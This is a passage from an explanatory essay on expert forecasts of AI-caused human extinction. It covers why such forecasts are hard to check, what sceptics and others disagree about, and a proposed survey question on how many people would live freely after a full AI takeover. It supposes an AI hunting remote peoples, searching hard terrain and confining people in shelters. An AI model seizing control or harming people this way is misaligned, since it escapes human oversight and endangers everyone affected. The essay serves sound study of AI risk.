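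Careful surveys improve on this by using the same question for everyone and having people explain their answers, but they don't establish whether the answers are right. Karger says researchers don't know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, and even waiting won't help much. A forecaster who gives extinction by 2100 a 0.38% chance gives survival 99.62%, while one who says 3% gives survival 97%, so humanity's survival to 2100 would favour the first forecaster by a ratio of only about 1.03 to 1.

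The forecasts are more useful as a record of what people disagree about. Sceptics are confident partly because they think killing everyone would be difficult, and many forecasters expect remote peoples to be too harmless to hunt. Finding out how fast an AI's industry could grow, or how well it could search difficult terrain, would provide evidence on both points.

None of the surveys described here asked how many people would be living freely ten, fifty and a hundred years after a full takeover. That question would be a better way to study survival outside the AI's care, because an expert who gives a 90% chance that humanity avoids extinction might expect villages in Papua New Guinea to carry on as before, or every living person to be in a shelter that the AI built.
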